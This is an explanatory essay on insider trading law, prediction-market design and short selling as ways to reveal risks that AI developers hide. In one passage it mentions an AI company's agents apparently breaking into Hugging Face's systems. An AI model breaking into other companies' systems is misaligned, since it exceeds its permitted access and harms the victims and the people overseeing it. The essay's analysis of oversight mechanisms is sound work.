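In the United States, the CFTC regulates event contracts. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, does not impose a general duty on traders to reveal what they know, as Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*. A trade generally breaks the law only if the trader obtained or used confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

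An airline can trade fuel contracts using its own private plans, but an AI engineer who bets on information covered by a confidentiality agreement takes a much greater legal risk, because that information belongs to the employer. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 has no exception for trades that warn the public. Betting also makes a criminal trade secrets case easier to bring, because it shows that the engineer meant to profit.

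On 23 April 2026, federal prosecutors brought their first case over insider trading on a prediction market. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), they charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, with using classified information about the American operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on 13 Polymarket trades. The CFTC brought its own action. Mitts says that Van Dyke was easy to trace because he used a personal email address, and that most informed trading is difficult or impossible to detect.

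Spagnuolo's position is closer to that of an AI insider, and the law is less settled. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts his alleged gains at over $1.2 million and calls the allegations novel. On 2 September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) gives his defence in its headline. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* reports that the case may also clarify how far American agencies can police trading abroad.

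Prosecutors can also use wire fraud law, but Mitts and Ofir point out that it requires the information to have had commercial value to its owner. A launch date probably has such value. A failed safety test is a less obvious case, although a company could argue that a competitor would learn from it.

The exchanges have their own rules, some of which prohibit more than the law does. Kalshi imposed a $20,000 penalty on a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for betting on the star's videos, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*. The editor had traded only about $4,000 and also lost the job, according to Fortune (2026).

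Polymarket and Kalshi once courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets provide a signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But exchanges also have a commercial reason to keep insiders out, because ordinary customers may leave if they expect to lose to them.

Traders are also becoming less anonymous. In November, the CFTC announced new reporting requirements for some event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, 2026, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*). From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The SEC is also watching for insider trading on prediction markets, especially in contracts on company earnings (Stephanie, 2026, *SEC eyes enforcement action over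 prediction market insider trading*).

### Could a market reveal a hidden danger?

Prediction markets have some advantages over the other channels. An insider can trade in minutes, while an SEC award can take years. The insider can also profit from knowing about a danger that breaks no law, if someone has written a suitable contract. They also don't need to convince an editor that readers will understand the story.

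A prediction market can reveal a risk only if someone has listed a contract on it. When OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs in late May 2026, nobody outside the company had a reason to list a contract on whether its agents would break into Hugging Face by July. A broader contract might have covered any AI developer whose agents broke into another company's systems. Traders could then have raised the price without revealing which company worried them.

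The CFTC might also block such a contract, since it can prohibit contracts that involve unlawful activity if it considers them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed a rule in June on when a contract "involves" an activity, and a contract on a break-in by an AI agent could well count as involving unlawful activity.

A more basic problem is that most contracts settle on what the public learns rather than what happened. The Medicare breach of June 2026, for example, became public only in late September, so a contract on whether anyone would announce such a breach by the end of August would have paid those who bet against it.

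An insider can therefore make money by moving the price in a direction that misleads outsiders. In the earlier example, the contract on a company announcing a breach traded at 10 cents. An insider who knows that the breach has happened and that managers plan to hide it might put the chance of an announcement at 2%. The insider would then push the price down to 2 cents, for an expected gain of about $50. Outsiders would see the price fall and feel reassured.

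Thin markets are also cheap to manipulate. With b at $1,000, a competitor could create a scare by pushing the price from 10% to 60% for at most $811. If an honest insider had raised the price to 60%, the company could push it back to 10%, risking at most $1,792. In theory the wrong price attracts informed traders, since anyone who knows that 60% is right can expect to make another $750 by correcting it. But the only informed person may be an engineer who has already traded once and is afraid to do it again.

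Real contracts on AI companies can be thinly traded too. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had total trading of $319,365, hardly more than the 13 wallets bet on OpenAI's browser. At the quoted prices, buying both sides of the bet on a valuation between $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion cost $1.06, for a certain payout of $1. That six-cent gap discourages small bets based on slightly better information.

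Some traders can influence the event they are betting on. An engineer who has bet on a security breach could leave a password where an attacker will find it, and a manager who has bet against an announcement could delay it. Levin and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from trading on confidential information. The temptation is small when the most anyone can win is about $2,300, but a larger market increases both the temptation and the reward for an honest insider.

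Market prices are public, so they can also reveal information to people who should not have it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets and warned that if speculators can spot insiders' bets in real time, foreign intelligence agencies can too. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes the same problem. Similarly, a contract on whether a developer will admit that someone stole its model could reveal to other hackers that the developer's security was weak.

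### Subsidies and audits

A sponsor could make markets on AI risks more liquid by subsidizing them. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, argues that the subsidy parameter, b, should reflect how important a question is. It also notes that the sponsor pays for information that everyone else gets free. A government or charity might accept that, but a private exchange has little reason to.

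The engineer in the first section's example needs an expected gain of more than $35,000 to trade, assuming a 1% chance of losing $5 million. If the contract starts at 10 cents and the engineer is certain that it will pay, b has to be at least $15,200. The engineer would also have to put up about $68,000 to push the price to 99 cents.

If the events in 10 of 100 such questions happen, and traders work out all the answers, the sponsor loses about $490,000 in total, which is cheap. But if the engineer has a 5% chance of being caught, as might be the case once exchanges hold traders' identities, b has to be about $102,000 and the total loss rises to $3.3 million. These figures leave out the risk of prosecution, which no plausible subsidy would cover.

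An independent audit could settle contracts on questions that a company would prefer not to answer. For example, a contract might pay out if an auditor finds that the company skipped a test its safety framework required. An insider would then be betting on whether the company skipped the test rather than on whether managers will admit it.

To save money, the sponsor could audit ten of the 100 questions, chosen at random, and refund all bets on the rest. An insider's bet would then count only one time in ten, so b would have to be ten times as large to offer the same reward. The sponsor's expected loss to traders would stay the same because it would pay out on a tenth as many questions. At $400,000 each, the audits would cost $4 million instead of $40 million. But the engineer would need to put up about $680,000, which few people could do discreetly.

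The auditors would need monitoring too. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes an accounting firm employee who allegedly bet on companies the firm audits. An auditor who can decide the outcome of a bet could cheat even more easily than one who only learns it early.

The audit also requires access, which a company with something to hide is likely to refuse unless a law compels it. If regulators can already order audits, the market mainly helps them decide where to look. A confidential tip could do that too, and could include evidence.

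Lawmakers could also allow employees to bet on inside information, but most current proposals would discourage it. Mitts and Ofir want regulators to confirm that employees who bet on an employer's secrets are breaking the law, and Mitts thinks companies' own compliance departments will be the most effective enforcers. A developer could instead let its staff trade small amounts on its safety record. This would probably remove the deception on which liability depends, because the employer would have agreed to the trades. However, companies with more to hide would probably be less willing to agree.

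### Share prices and short sellers

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave investors another way to bet on what a developer is hiding. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Some investigate companies, bet against them and then publish what they found. Unlike a trader on a prediction market, they want everyone to see the evidence, because publishing it makes the price fall.

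The Supreme Court case *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) shows how trading on inside information can expose wrongdoing when other channels fail. In 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance company Equity Funding, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that its assets were largely fraudulent. Secrist said employees had already made similar complaints to regulators, who had not acted. Dirks investigated and urged the Wall Street Journal to publish the story, but it declined. He also told clients, who sold more than $16 million of their holdings in the company. The share price fell from $26 to less than $15 in about two weeks, the stock exchange halted trading, and California's insurance regulators then found the evidence of fraud.

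The SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information. The Supreme Court overturned the censure because Secrist had spoken to expose a fraud and not for personal benefit, so Dirks had not joined in any breach of duty. An AI insider who gives a short seller evidence of fraud for the same reason may therefore avoid liability for insider trading, though not for breaking a confidentiality agreement. This defence fails if the insider takes a share of the profits, and an employee who bets directly against the company's shares is in an even weaker position. The short seller gets the money, and the insider's only legal reward is that someone acts on the evidence.

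A short seller has reason to check a tip carefully, since a $10 million bet against a company loses $3 million if the shares rise by 30%. But the seller can profit from an exaggerated report by buying the shares back before anyone disproves it. Investors have to allow for that motive, as readers do when an unnamed source has a grudge.

Short sellers do best when the hidden fact threatens the whole business. In 2020, Hindenburg Research revealed that the truck maker Nikola had filmed a prototype rolling down a hill to make it look as if it could drive. But if a company worth $1.5 trillion conceals a breach that will cost it $5 billion, its shares should fall by only about 0.3% when the truth comes out. A fall that small would not pay for an investigation or stand out from ordinary daily price movements.

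The share price also reflects every reason to buy or sell, while an event contract at least specifies what traders are betting on. Even a large fall in the price might be due to a lost customer or a rise in interest rates. The price also reflects harm to shareholders rather than to other people. If a company quietly halves its safety testing, it saves money and releases its model sooner, while people outside the company bear most of the added risk. Investors who learned of this might sell because they expect lawsuits or buy because they expect higher profits.
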